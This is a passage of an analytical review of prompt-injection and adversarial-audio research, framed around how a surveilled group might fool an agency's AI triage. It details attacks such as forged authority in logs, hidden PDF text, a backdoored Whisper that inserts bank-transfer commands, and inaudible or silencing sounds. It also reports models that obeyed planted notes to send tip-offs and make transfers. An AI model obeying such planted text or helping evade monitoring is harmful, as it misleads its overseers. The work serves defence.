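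Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 13% and 73%, with GPT-4 at 21%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95%, although GPT-4 had helped to write the test, which may have given it an advantage. Extra training raised the average score of the seven models that OpenAI had not made to 95.5%, but it also made them worse at answering questions they should have answered, and their average on those fell from 68% to 50%. The test questions were harmless and mostly undisguised, so these scores do not indicate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

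A later paper, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), gives each token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. The software rotates the embedding of every token that comes from data, so "send" in a message no longer matches "send" in an instruction. It does this after the message arrives, so the sender cannot forge the difference. Without any training on attacks, the modified models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than ordinary versions of the same models at separating instructions from data. On one set of injections hidden in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

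The software has to identify in advance which text is data. This is difficult for a general assistant but easy for an interception office, because everything it collects is data. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as a design their theorem does not cover. That seems to give the design too much credit, since it applies its rotation only at the model's input, and the later layers still mix instructions with data.

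Shbita, Hind and colleagues at IBM came closer to imitating a parameterised query in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026). They reserved six tokens that ordinary text cannot produce and used them to wrap each instruction and each piece of data in its own named block. They trained two small models to carry out only the instruction that a separate command names, and to treat all data as material to be read, not obeyed. On two public collections of known attacks, success rates fell from 53–100% to 0.02–5.6%. The larger model lost 1.4 points of average ability and the smaller one lost none.

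Unlike a database, which cannot run the text in its blank, these models could still follow an instruction in a data block, though they have learned not to. An agency would also have to keep the marking intact through its whole analysis pipeline. When a model translates a message, the translation is new text that the software must mark as data before the next model receives it. If the software treats the translation as the agency's own writing, a planted instruction gains authority at the second step that it didn't have at the first.

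## Experiments with written material

Researchers outside the agencies rarely have access to intercepted messages, so they test prompt injection on other written material, such as security logs, research papers, product documents and a mock-up of a seized computer. The security logs are the most similar to what the monitoring office collects.

### Logs that intruders partly write

For *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries for each test, of which 120 recorded an attack on a computer system and 80 recorded ordinary traffic. They planted text in one field of each hostile entry, such as the username that an intruder had tried to log in with, and left the ordinary entries unchanged. Then gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, either labelled the entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

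The planted text came in four classes. Override commands were orders for the model to drop its instructions and call the entry benign. False claims of authority were notes supposedly written by an administrator who had already cleared the entry. Forged structure was an imitation of the marks that show where a log ends, followed by an invented verdict. Disguised commands were override commands made to look like encoded data.

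The software around the model also had four set-ups. The plain one gave the model the raw fields and a short description of its role. The tagged one put tags around each field and stated that the contents were untrusted data. The filtered one added a program that blanked out likely injection phrases. The fixed-answer one kept the tags without the filter and forced the output into a set form, such as one of three labels. Four classes, four set-ups and three jobs make 48 combinations.

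The table gives the attack success rate for the two classes that worked best.

| Planted text | Job | Plain | Tagged | Filtered | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | Label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority | Summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority | Advice | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure | Label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure | Summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
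| Forged structure | Advice | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Override commands never got a hostile entry labelled benign in any set-up, and they rarely affected the summaries or advice. Disguised commands failed in every test. False claims of authority led the plain labeller to mark 82 of the 120 hostile entries (68%) as benign. The tags, which are easy to add, cut that share to 15%.

The rise from 15% to 33% with fixed answers is odd, since that set-up was meant to be stricter. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice makes the model more likely to follow the forged authority. They did not test this, and both set-ups gave the model the same tagged input, so the step that converted the model's answers into labels may have caused some of the rise. With 120 hostile entries per combination, differences of less than about eight points could be chance, but this rise is too big for that.

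Summaries did worse than labels because a summary involves more decisions. To label an entry, the model makes one choice from a short list, and signs of an attack strongly influence that choice. To summarise the entry, it has to decide which facts to mention, which to leave out and how confident to sound, and planted text can affect any of these decisions. In most of the corrupted summaries, the model left out the attack or played it down without calling the entry benign, so a supervisor who searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

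Some of the gap between summaries and labels comes from the scoring, because a label could go wrong in only one way, while a summary counted as corrupted if it accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or ended with a verdict of harmless. The counts are also a little unclear. Pandey and Bhujang report that no forged-structure summary had an explicit benign label, yet the sample summary they print has one.

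None of the 48 combinations shows how gpt-4o-mini handled the hostile entries without planted text. The failed injections are a rough substitute. The model labelled none of those entries benign, so it would probably have missed few hostile entries without planted text, unless the clumsy commands made the entries look more suspicious.

Pandey and Bhujang's figures may not apply to newer models. They had also built a simulator from earlier published results, and it predicted that override commands would hide 92% of entries from the plain labeller. The real figure was zero, because the older results no longer described the models in use. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against models that use tools, gives some idea of how models have changed. Attackers compromised gpt-4o-mini in 33.8% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4%. But they also compromised GPT-5 in 26.3%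 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 41.9%, so an office can't assume that a more recent model is safer.

### The group's ten messages

Suppose, only as an illustration, that the monitored group adds a false claim of authority to each of its ten messages, that the rates for log entries also apply in the monitoring office, and that the model would otherwise have shown the staff all twenty important messages.

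At a 68% success rate, about seven of the ten messages fall below the cutoff, and the staff see 13 of the day's 20 important messages. If the office puts tags around the messages and the rate drops to 15%, the group hides one or two, and the staff see 18 or 19.

Even a 68% success rate may not be enough for the group. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all ten messages disappear is 0.68 to the tenth power, or about 2%. On the other 98% of days, somebody in the office opens at least one message with the planted text still in it, and then has a reason to pull everything else from the same account. Independence is a doubtful assumption, though, because ten copies of the same wording sent to the same model may well all work or all fail. A group that needs to hide just one message on one day has about a two in three chance of success.

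The office also differs from the log study in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Hostile entries made up 60% of the logs, while important messages make up 0.2% of the office's traffic. The office also ranks its messages instead of labelling them, so planted text only has to make a message look less interesting than 200 others, which may be easier than making it look harmless.

### A current model on similar work

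*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) is the nearest test of a current model. Canale simulated a large company's network, modelled on what Google has published about its own, and ran 26 types of attack through it. Ordinary software picked out suspicious events and combined them into alerts. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. If the model answered "benign" with enough confidence, the system closed the alert and no analyst saw it. The models were Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

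The model stage removed 90% of the false alarms. It also closed the alerts for 31% to 44% of the real attacks that reached it, even when no attacker tried to mislead it, and that share rose when attackers wrote cover stories into the fields they controlled. A cover story gives an innocent explanation for a suspicious event, so in Breitinger and colleagues' terms it is a lie, not an injection. Telling the model that the fields are data offers little protection, because the model still has to weigh that data. Canale later reduced the missed attacks to a handful by using fixed rules to send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts.

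If the monitoring office's model made unprompted mistakes at Canale's rate, it would miss six to nine of the twenty important messages even without an attack. An injection campaign that hid seven would then look, from the totals, like a slightly worse day than usual. The office could tell an attack from ordinary mistakes only by going back to the messages.

### Text that people can't see

In the log study, anyone who opened an entry could see the planted text. But a document can also give the model text that a person looking at the page cannot see, and this is fairly easy to do in a PDF.

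A PDF file is mostly a list of drawing commands, each placing a character shape at some position on the page. A viewer carries out the commands to draw the page. Software that extracts the text for a language model often doesn't draw the page. It collects the character codes from the commands and converts them to letters using a table stored in the same file. The PDF standard doesn't require the drawn page and the extracted text to agree. The format is much older than language models, and keeping the text separate from the drawing lets people search and copy it and lets screen readers work for blind users.

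Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, systematically searched the standard for places where the text a person sees can differ from the text a program extracts, and confirmed 25, which fall into four families. In the first, text can be present but invisible, for instance because it lies off the page. In the second, the stored table can give letters different from those drawn. In the third, text in columns can come out in a different order from the one a person would follow. In the fourth, the file can lack some font information, so each extraction program fills the gap in its own way. A filter that looks for invisible text catches only the first family, because in the other three everything on the page is visible.

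Liu and Ming then planted false claims in test documents and asked seven commercial services to summarise them or answer questions about them. Each service repeated false claims through 12 to 21 of the 25 gaps. A gap counted if it worked at least once in ten tries. This rule is lenient, but 161 of the 169 successes worked at least eight times out of ten. When Liu and Ming removed the gaps and kept the visible text, none of 1,260 runs produced a planted claim.

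The extraction software mattered more than the model. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were exposed through the same 15 gaps. Liu and Ming found that GPT-5.4 was exposed through 21 gaps on OpenAI's own service and 17 on Microsoft's cloud. Running a model on an isolated internal network, as security agencies prefer to, would not help by itself. Of two popular programs for running models on a local computer, one passed the false text to the model through 16 of the gaps and the other through 17.

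Software can avoid the problem by giving the model an image of each page, so that the model gets what a person would see, but this costs more. One company's chat website resisted all 25 gaps on documents of up to 80 pages, but 21 of them worked at 120 pages, probably because the site had switched to extracting text, which users had no way of knowing.

An analyst in the monitoring office could therefore open a suspect's attachment, see an ordinary invoice, and not know why the model's summary describes something else. Liu and Ming planted claims rather than instructions, so their results show that the model receives hidden text and treats it as part of the document, but not how often a model would obey a hidden command.

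In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested whether software can detect hidden instructions before the model receives them. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained a hidden instruction. Meta's PromptGuard detector received only the extracted text and caught 25% of the injected files. A detector that also examined the drawing commands caught 971 of the 973 in the test set. The difference makes sense because the best evidence of an injection is often that the text was invisible, and extraction discards that evidence.

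The better detector also flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. If the office received 10,000 PDFs a day, that rate would produce about 400 false alarms, twice as many files as its staff can open. All the files came from one generator, so the detector had an easier task than it would have with real attachments. To test this, Thienpreecha and Subramanian left some hiding methods out of the training data. On one, which spread the message across the page as an acrostic, the detector scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

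### Research papers and uploaded files

In academic reviewing, as in surveillance, the person being judged writes the text. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, hid a line of tiny white text in each of 26 papers rejected by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They then asked GPT-4o, through the ordinary ChatGPT website, to review the papers and rate them out of ten. They used four review requests that working researchers had written for them, and repeated each test ten times.

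Without the hidden text, GPT-4o gave these rejected papers an average of 7.93. With a hidden line asking for the highest possible scores, the average rose to 9.79. Scores from OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, rose from 6.40 to 9.39 on the two papers it was tested on. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores rose much less, from 7.23 to 7.78 with the same request and to 8.19 with a different one.

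The hidden text imitated a marker that chat software uses to open a user's turn, and much of its effect depended on this marker. One variant asked the model to use Cyrillic letters in its review, which would later prove that a machine had written it. This succeeded in at least 90% of trials on two papers, but without the marker the rate fell to 0% on one paper and 5% on the other. That fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models may use a text's appearance to identify whose words it contains.

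*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that authors have hidden prompt injections in real paper submissions, and that the ICLR rules for 2026 treat this as research misconduct. Collu and colleagues tested five injections that other people had found in real papers, and none had a measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings. A casual attempt may therefore fail even against a model that a patient attacker can manipulate.

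They also tested an attacker who, like the monitored group, doesn't know which model will process the paper. They planted three versions of an attack in each paper, one for each company's model. Each version was written as a message from a user in a personal crisis, so that the model would respond to the crisis instead of writing the review. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned the review every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 43% of the time. They arrived at the Claude version after dozens of failed attempts and after studying instructions that Anthropic has published for its models.

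The ratings may overstate how easily a monitored group could manipulate a model, because GPT-4o was already generous and the hidden text made it more so. A monitored group, by contrast, wants a model that is screening for threats to find nothing of interest, and the log study is better evidence of how easily that can be done.

In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025), published the same month, Lian, Wang and colleagues ran a simpler test on uploaded files. They put one plain line in the middle of a Word document, uploaded it to seven chat services and asked for a summary. They used four versions of the line, with instructions to refuse the task, write an unrelated sentence, send the user to a web address, or describe the document disparagingly.

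Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four lines, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o ignored them all. The disparaging description worked on five of the seven services, including Perplexity, which resisted the other three lines. It is the most useful of the four to someone who wants an intelligence report to discount a source, and the hardest to notice, because the user still gets a summary.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o look safe in Lian and colleagues' test, but they are the two models that Collu and colleagues stopped from reviewing papers every time. The results differ because Lian and colleagues used a single line per attack, the same for every service, while Collu and colleagues kept rewriting theirs until it worked. Passing the first kind of test therefore shows only that one fixed sentence failed.

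### False facts in product documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models that extracted information from invented supplier documents to fill in safety summaries, customs forms, maintenance orders and similar records. Injections succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Half of the trials added the injection to the end of the operator's prompt, which a person under surveillance could not do. When the injection was in the source document, the rate was 57%.

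Success rates varied widely among the five kinds of planted text. Override commands succeeded least often, in 47.7% of trials. Falsification, in which the planted text told the model that some fact in the document was wrong and supplied a false one, succeeded most often. It worked every time on GPT-4o and 45% of the time on a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives its version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another). The Sonnet model resisted almost everything else. Override commands never worked on it, and instructions to leave information out worked 5% of the time.

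Watson and colleagues think that falsification works because a correction looks like a normal part of the job. This fits Canale's cover stories and the log study, where false claims of authority worked better than commands. False claims failed in Thornton's code-review experiment, but training seems to have done more to stop models obeying strangers than to stop them believing strangers. Believing strangers is the more serious failing in intelligence work, because people under surveillance lie for reasons unrelated to the model.

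The Claude model sometimes did what an analyst would want. In one record it flagged a suspected injection about the price and used the real price. In another it flagged a confidential reference number as apparently out of place, but printed the number in the warning. A model can therefore report an injection and still carry out part of it, which matters if the report goes to someone who should not see the contents.

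### Notes on a seized computer

Breitinger and colleagues ran the tests closest to a police investigation. They built copies of computer disks containing invented evidence and connected a language model to Autopsy, a program that investigators use to examine seized devices. One disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a text file, made to look like an automatic classifier's report, that identified the animals as triceratopses. When asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, Google's small gemma-4-12b model answered no and cited the file.

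The model had not seen the photographs because the connection to Autopsy returned everything as text. An examiner who opened them would have seen at once that they contradicted the note. As a fix, the researchers let two models view the images, and one of the two reported the contradiction.

The other two tests were action attacks. In one, a planted note led the model to write a false warning in the examiner's working folder, saying that the disk was corrupt and its data unreliable. In the other, a note led the model to send a tip-off by contacting a web address. The model's reasoning in that run mentioned that the note might be an attack, but the model complied anyway. Both attacks required the examiner to have given the model extra permissions, to write files in the first case and to use the network in the second.

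These are demonstrations rather than measurements, since each reported result is a single run on a small model. In wider trials, the notes worked less often on larger models. Attacks often failed only because the model never opened the planted file. This would not happen at the triage step of the monitoring office, where the model receives every message.

### Translation, and what else is missing

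A failed injection can also do damage. Most of these experiments count it as a success for the defender when a model ignores a planted sentence. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* that ignoring can mean two things. A model asked to translate a text containing a planted question might correctly translate the question along with the rest, or it might leave the question out. Tests that check only whether the model answered the question score both the same.

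The test set contains 1,168 examples of translation, editing, counting and picking out names. In each, following the planted sentence, processing it with the rest of the text and skipping it leave different traces in the output. No model had low rates of both following and skipping. Llama 3.3 70B followed the planted sentence in 52% of examples and skipped it in 3.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 followed it in 15% and skipped it in 32%, while GPT-5.4 Mini followed it in 38% and skipped it in 10%. Giving models more time to reason made them follow fewer planted sentences but did not make them skip fewer.

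Skipping text that contains commands may be an acceptable tradeoff for an email assistant. But an office that translates intercepted messages could lose evidence this way even if nobody has attacked the model, because those messages are full of ordinary commands.

Hermon and colleagues translated from English into Spanish, Portuguese, German, French and Italian. An agency mostly needs translation into English, and from languages for which models have had less training text. The other experiments used planted text in English, except for a small test in which Collu and colleagues wrote their hidden line in another language. That test had little success, which is weak evidence that an injection in the group's own language would be less reliable.

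The test material is also written differently from phone messages. Pandey and Bhujang, Watson and colleagues, and Canale all generated their material, and the research papers that Collu and colleagues used are long, formal and complete. Phone messages are short and misspelled, and often make sense only alongside earlier ones. A planted paragraph would stand out among them to a person, and perhaps to a model. But a model with little context may give more weight to whatever explanation it finds.

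Most of the tests also gave the model one document at a time. The rhinoceros note shows that one file can change what a model reports about others, and Canale's alerts put up to 25 events in one input. None of these researchers measured how often one planted message in a batch of fifty distorts the summary of the other forty-nine, or sent planted text through translation, triage and drafting in turn to see whether each step weakens it or passes it on.

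## Experiments with speech

A monitoring office can have a speech recogniser transcribe a phone call for a language model, or it can give an *audio language model* the recording itself and a typed instruction. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) note in *You Are the Trigger* that the recogniser design is still widespread because it works with any text model, although the transcript keeps only the words. An audio model also receives the voice, which would appeal to an agency that wants to know who is speaking and whether they sound frightened.

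With either design, an attacker can try speaking an instruction aloud or altering a recording. The alterations are computed in advance to make the software produce a chosen result, regardless of what a person would hear.

### Instructions spoken aloud

When an office uses a speech recogniser, a spoken instruction reaches the language model in the transcript. The results for written text then apply, provided enough of the sentence survives. Krčo and colleagues measured the errors of an ordinary medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recogniser. It got 3.5% of words wrong in audiobooks and 12.5% in speeches from the European Parliament. At the higher rate, a 20-word instruction would have two or three words wrong, and a language model can usually still make sense of it. Intercepted calls are noisier than either set of recordings, and the people in them interrupt each other.

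A caller can speak an instruction to the model without any knowledge of the software, but the other person on the call will hear it, and so will anyone who plays the recording. If the instruction works, the call gets a low score and nobody plays the recording, but if it fails, a member of staff hears the caller talking to a machine.

An audio model will follow a spoken instruction only if its developers trained it to take instructions by voice, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Voice assistants need that ability, but an office that types its instructions could choose a model that only analyses recordings. This would help against spoken instructions, but Chen and colleagues found that it did not stop computed ones.

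### Changes computed to steer the answer

Their April 2026 study assumes an attacker much like the people in intercepted calls, who supplies a recording and can neither see nor change the user's instruction to the model. But the attacker needs a copy of the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The attacker first picks the words that should open the model's answer, such as "The audio is empty". A program with a copy of the model can then calculate how likely that opening is and which small changes to the sound would make it more likely. It makes the changes and repeats the calculation two or three thousand times. Since the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, the program works on 100 different instructions, so that the changes do not depend on any one of them. It also keeps the changes close to a natural echo, like that of a slightly emptier room. After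 the chosen opening, the model tends to continue in line with it. If the opening is a statement that the model will search the web, and the model has a search tool, it usually runs the search.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 openly available models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion weights. They altered 15-second recordings and tried each one with 100 instructions that the program had not used. The goals were to make the model report that it could hear nothing, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a harmful link, adopt a silly persona or misuse a tool. Average success rates for these goals ranged from 79% to 96%. Only SpeechGPT mostly resisted, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It converts sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives an attacker fewer ways to influence it.

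Three of the models could use tools. In one test, the altered recording had to make the model look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. This worked 95% of the time on one model but 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. An analyst asked to approve an email while the model was processing a phone call would have good reason to play the recording.

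Recordings of phone calls are usually much longer than 15 seconds, so Chen and colleagues also tested longer clips in which they had altered only 15 seconds. They tried to make Google's Gemma-3n, one of the models that do not take spoken instructions, report that the audio was empty. The success rate was 97% for a one-minute clip and fell steadily to 58% for a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds instead of 15 raised the ten-minute rate to 89%. Computing the changes for a single clip took half an hour to two hours on two specialised processors, so a caller could not do it during a conversation.

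The study calls the changes imperceptible, but it measured this with standard formulas for sound quality and did not test it with listeners. The formulas compared each altered recording with a version that already had an echo, so they do not count the echo as a change. That may not matter for a phone call, where a slight echo would not seem suspicious.

Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could manage without an exact copy of the target model. They took altered recordings that had worked against models on their own machines and sent them to models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral. Success rates against hosted versions of those same models were 52% to 98%, depending on the goal. Voxtral-Small, a larger Mistral model, shares its *encoder*, the part that converts sound into numbers, with a model they had copied, but uses a different language model. Success rates against it were 14%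 to 65%, and the claim of empty audio worked 57% of the time.

Developers often reuse public encoders, so partial success of this kind could reach models that an attacker has never seen. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) seem to go further in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. They steered Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio with consistently high success and without using its language model. However, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, point out that this attack changes the encoder's numbers inside the running system, whereas a caller can only change the sound.

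### Making a model output nothing

A language model finishes its output by producing a special token that marks the end. If it produces that token first, the output is empty. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, computed a 3.2-second sound that has this effect. They placed the same sound in front of every recording, whereas Chen and colleagues altered each recording separately.

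The 3.2-second sound silenced Qwen2-Audio almost every time. It silenced IBM's Granite-Speech on 98.5% of recordings when the software took the most likely token at each step. With beam search, a common method that keeps several possible outputs going and chooses the best complete one, the rate fell to 46%, partly because the default settings favoured longer outputs. When Granite-Speech did produce something, it sometimes invented phrases and repeated them, which an analyst would notice. A 0.64-second sound failed on both models. That length had been enough to silence the medium version of Whisper in earlier work by the same Cambridge group, so an office that uses a separate recogniser such as Whisper is exposed to the same attack.

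Ma and colleagues computed the sound using English audiobooks and an instruction to transcribe. The same sound also silenced Qwen2-Audio on 98% of Chinese recordings, 94% of Japanese, 92% of French and 74% of German. When they asked the model to translate into French instead, the German figure dropped to 59% and the others stayed at about 89% or higher. An attacker may therefore not need to know the exact task.

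The silencing could also be selective. One version silenced 92% of recordings of women and, by mistake, 15% of recordings of men. Another silenced 85% of English recordings and none of the French ones. Each recording had one speaker, so the tests do not show whether a sound could remove one side of a conversation.

An empty transcript suits a group that wants to go unnoticed because it leaves very little to find. A false summary may contradict another call, and an analyst may come across a planted sentence in a transcript. An empty transcript looks like those the monitoring office receives every day from unanswered calls, pocket dials and voicemails with no message. The damage also lasts longer. A later search of the archive can find a written message that scored low, but a text search cannot find a call without a transcript unless someone processes the recording again.

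The office could catch much of this with a simple check that detects speech without recognising words and flags, for example, a ten-minute conversation with an empty transcript. The check would fail if the attack replaced the transcript with a few harmless sentences, but none of these studies tried that.

Ma and colleagues tested only two models and, like Chen and colleagues, needed the models' weights. They also put the sound at the start of a digital file. A person who sends a voice message controls its first three seconds, but a caller rarely does, because a recorded call usually opens with a greeting or, in American prisons, an announcement that the line is recorded.

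### Instructions masked by ordinary speech

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested an attack that did not need a copy of any model. The researchers took recordings of people asking a voice assistant for something and mixed in a second voice with a different instruction. They tried ten ways of disguising the second voice on 11 audio models, each connected to simulated tools. On average the models followed the second voice 49% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable model in the test, followed it most often, at 69%. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed it least often, at 27%, but it also carried out only 42% of users' requests when there was no second voice, so some of its resistance was probably a failure to make out the words.

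Liu and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers from their laboratory, aged 20 to 40, to use an AI smartphone while equipment nearby played the second instruction. The volunteers asked for the weather and a travel route without knowing when an attack would come. Ten trials of each kind of disguise produced 600 judgments. The table shows what the volunteers noticed alongside the average success rates from the test of 11 models.

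| Disguise | Average success, 11 models | What the volunteers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Pitched at or above the limit of human hearing | 76% | Seldom noticed or understood anything |
| Distorted to resemble noise, clicks or whispering | 34% | Often noticed an odd sound |
| Ordinary speech, but fast, in dialect or in a foreign language | 57% | Often noticed a voice without understanding it |

The results behind the middle figure range widely, from 6% for whispering to 76% for short pulses of sound. On the smartphone, the inaudible instructions worked about 60% of the time. The twenty colleagues of the researchers were a small and unusually young group. But younger people hear high pitches better, so the figures for inaudible sound probably don't overstate how well it goes unnoticed.

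*Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes a similar result with ordinary loudspeakers, which played near-ultrasonic instructions to voice-driven models. Listeners could not distinguish the playback from background sound alone. Most of the instructions were jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce material its developers tried to prevent.

Inaudible instructions are less useful than they first appear against an agency that records calls, because the recording probably contains them at a normal pitch, where an analyst could hear them. People in the room can't hear the original very high-pitched signal, but a phone's microphone produces ordinary sound as a by-product of picking it up, and the model receives that sound. By contrast, everyone can hear instructions spoken in a dialect or a foreign language, but they pass as conversation unless the listener knows the language.

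The success rates may also be higher than a monitoring office would see, because the models were acting as voice assistants. A voice assistant is meant to carry out spoken requests, so the experiment tested which of two voices it would follow. A model with a typed instruction to summarise a call should follow neither. Even so, the models picked an instruction out of overlapping talk 56% of the time when it was in dialect and 72% of the time when it was in a foreign language. An office therefore cannot count on crosstalk or an unfamiliar accent to garble an instruction.

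### A recogniser that someone has tampered with

In all of these experiments the attacker changes the sound, not the software. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues instead altered a speech recogniser so that it adds an instruction to the transcript whenever one chosen person speaks. That person says nothing unusual and need not know about the alteration.

This attack requires access to the model itself, because the attacker has to retrain it. A dishonest employee or someone who broke into the supplier could do that, but a caller could not. Krčo and colleagues first trained Whisper to tell 251 speakers apart while still transcribing their speech. They then trained it on a mix of recordings of the actor Judi Dench with altered transcripts and other people's speech with correct transcripts. Only two minutes of the Dench recordings were real, and the other 18 came from a program that imitated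 her voice.

In the test most relevant to an analysis pipeline, the added text asked for a $5,000 bank transfer. This text appeared in 93% of transcripts of new recordings of Dench and in 1.7% of transcripts of other people. When the researchers gave the altered transcripts to AI agents connected to a simulated bank, Claude Haiku made the transfer 48% of the time, GPT-4o 57%, Claude Sonnet 71% and Claude Opus 82%.

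Those agents received the transcript as a message from their own user, so the added sentence had the user's authority. The rates would probably be lower in an office that marked every transcript as untrusted content.

Another version reversed the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing a "not". It succeeded in only 35% of the sentences where the change was possible, and it made the recogniser less accurate for all speakers. On one standard set of recordings, errors rose from 6.7% to 19.7% of words, which a customer who tested the product should notice. When the attack worked, the transcript could show a suspect agreeing to something they had refused, in a sentence that reads so naturally that only someone who played the recording would find the change.

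A version that replaced the whole transcript with a fixed phrase worked on 90% of recordings of Dench but on only 50% to 68% of recordings of four other actors. Retraining the recogniser on clean data removed the tampering.

### What would carry over to intercepted calls

A traditional phone line carries only part of the voice, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. When Krčo and colleagues cut recordings down to that band, the success rate of their fixed phrase fell from 90% to 53%. The 53% is an average over three versions of the recogniser that they trained separately, and the spread is so wide that the attack must have failed almost completely in one version and worked almost every time in another. Background noise and a moderate echo reduced success less, to averages of 81% and 84%.

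Phone and messaging systems also compress sound with software called a *codec*, which discards details that listeners are unlikely to miss. These details often include small computed changes, so researchers had suggested compression as a defence. Roh and colleagues got around it by calculating their changes in the form a codec uses internally to represent sound, so that compression would tend to preserve them. They also included random compression in the calculation. When they included random compression but calculated changes to the raw sound instead, the success rate never passed 26%.

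The table shows how often the method made Qwen2.5-Omni, another Alibaba model, output an exact phrase chosen by the attacker. The recordings were compressed with Opus, a codec used for internet calls and voice messages. Bitrates are in kilobits per second, and a lower bitrate means heavier compression.

| Recording | No compression | 128 | 64 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests in English | 82% | 82% | 76% | 62% | 56% | 36% |
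| Job interview answers in English | 84% | 84% | 84% | 76% | 72% | 48% |
| Job interview answers in Mandarin | 21% | 21% | 21% | 17% | 13% | 4% |

Voice messages and good internet calls fall in the middle of the table. Ordinary mobile calls have long used about 12 kilobits per second, which is below the table's lowest column. Roh and colleagues include phone calls and the landline codec in their description of the attacker, but they tested only Opus, MP3 and AAC, a format common in streaming. AAC almost completely stopped the attack on banking requests for two of their three models. A landline might also weaken the attack, because it removes everything below 300 hertz, and about 42% of the energy in the computed changes lay below 400 hertz.

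The Mandarin figures are low even without compression. Roh and colleagues think the attack works better when the speech is in the same language as the operator's instructions, which would help an English-speaking agency that listens to foreign calls. But the silencing sound computed by Ma and colleagues worked well across languages, perhaps because the model only had to stop, while Roh and colleagues needed it to produce an exact English phrase. The silencing sound may therefore be the computed attack best suited to foreign-language calls. None of these studies followed a spoken instruction through transcription and then translation into English, the usual path for a foreign call in a recogniser-based system.

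Of these studies, only *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) sent its sound over a real phone network, AT&T's mobile network. Altered speech still produced wrong transcripts after the call, while people who heard altered speech by phone understood it about as well as ordinary speech. An attacker could not choose which wrong words appeared, so the alterations might hide what a caller said but could not plant an instruction. The recognisers tested are now seven years old.

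The attacks that are hardest for a listener to notice also require the most knowledge of the model. Chen, Ma, Roh and their respective colleagues all needed its weights, and Roh and colleagues found that changes computed for one model failed on the other two. An agency that keeps its choice of model secret is therefore fairly well protected against computed sounds, though not against instructions spoken aloud. Secrecy protects it less if it uses a popular open model, because an attacker can guess which model it uses and download the same one. Agencies have reason to use open models because they can run them on an isolated network.

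## Attempts observed in real use

Researchers planted the text in all of these experiments and could see its effect. Other people have planted text to influence a model that might judge their own software, job application, research paper or lawsuit, usually without knowing whether a model would be used, or which one.

### Notes to Cloudflare's AI reviewers

Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites, lets customers run small programs called Workers on its network. Some customers use them to host fake login pages or disguise where internet traffic comes from, so the company checks the scripts, partly with language models. In March 2026 its researchers were investigating a surge of scripts that relay traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), one script contained thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI reviewers. Comments are notes in code for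 human readers, and the computer skips them when it runs the program. These comments described the script, in several languages including Estonian and Croatian, as a legitimate and harmless private project.

The sample Cloudflare published contains false claims but no instructions, so by Breitinger and colleagues' definition it counts as a lie unless a model treats it as an instruction to approve the script. Cloudflare has not said whether the comments ever worked on its system. Its researchers noticed the comments because there were so many, and might well have missed a script with only three.

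The researchers first added similar comments to excerpts of about 1,500 words, which mostly made the models more suspicious. Because a working reviewer receives the whole script, they then tested 100 complete scripts that Cloudflare had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing, which means stealing passwords by imitating a trusted site. The researchers made 23 versions of each script, with up to 1,000 comments scattered through the code, and asked seven models whether each version was malicious. They did not name the models, but described three as frontier models and four as faster and cheaper. The test took 18,400 calls. Seven models would account for only 16,100, so the total probably includes an eighth model or a repeated run.

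The table shows the share of the malicious scripts that each model caught.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
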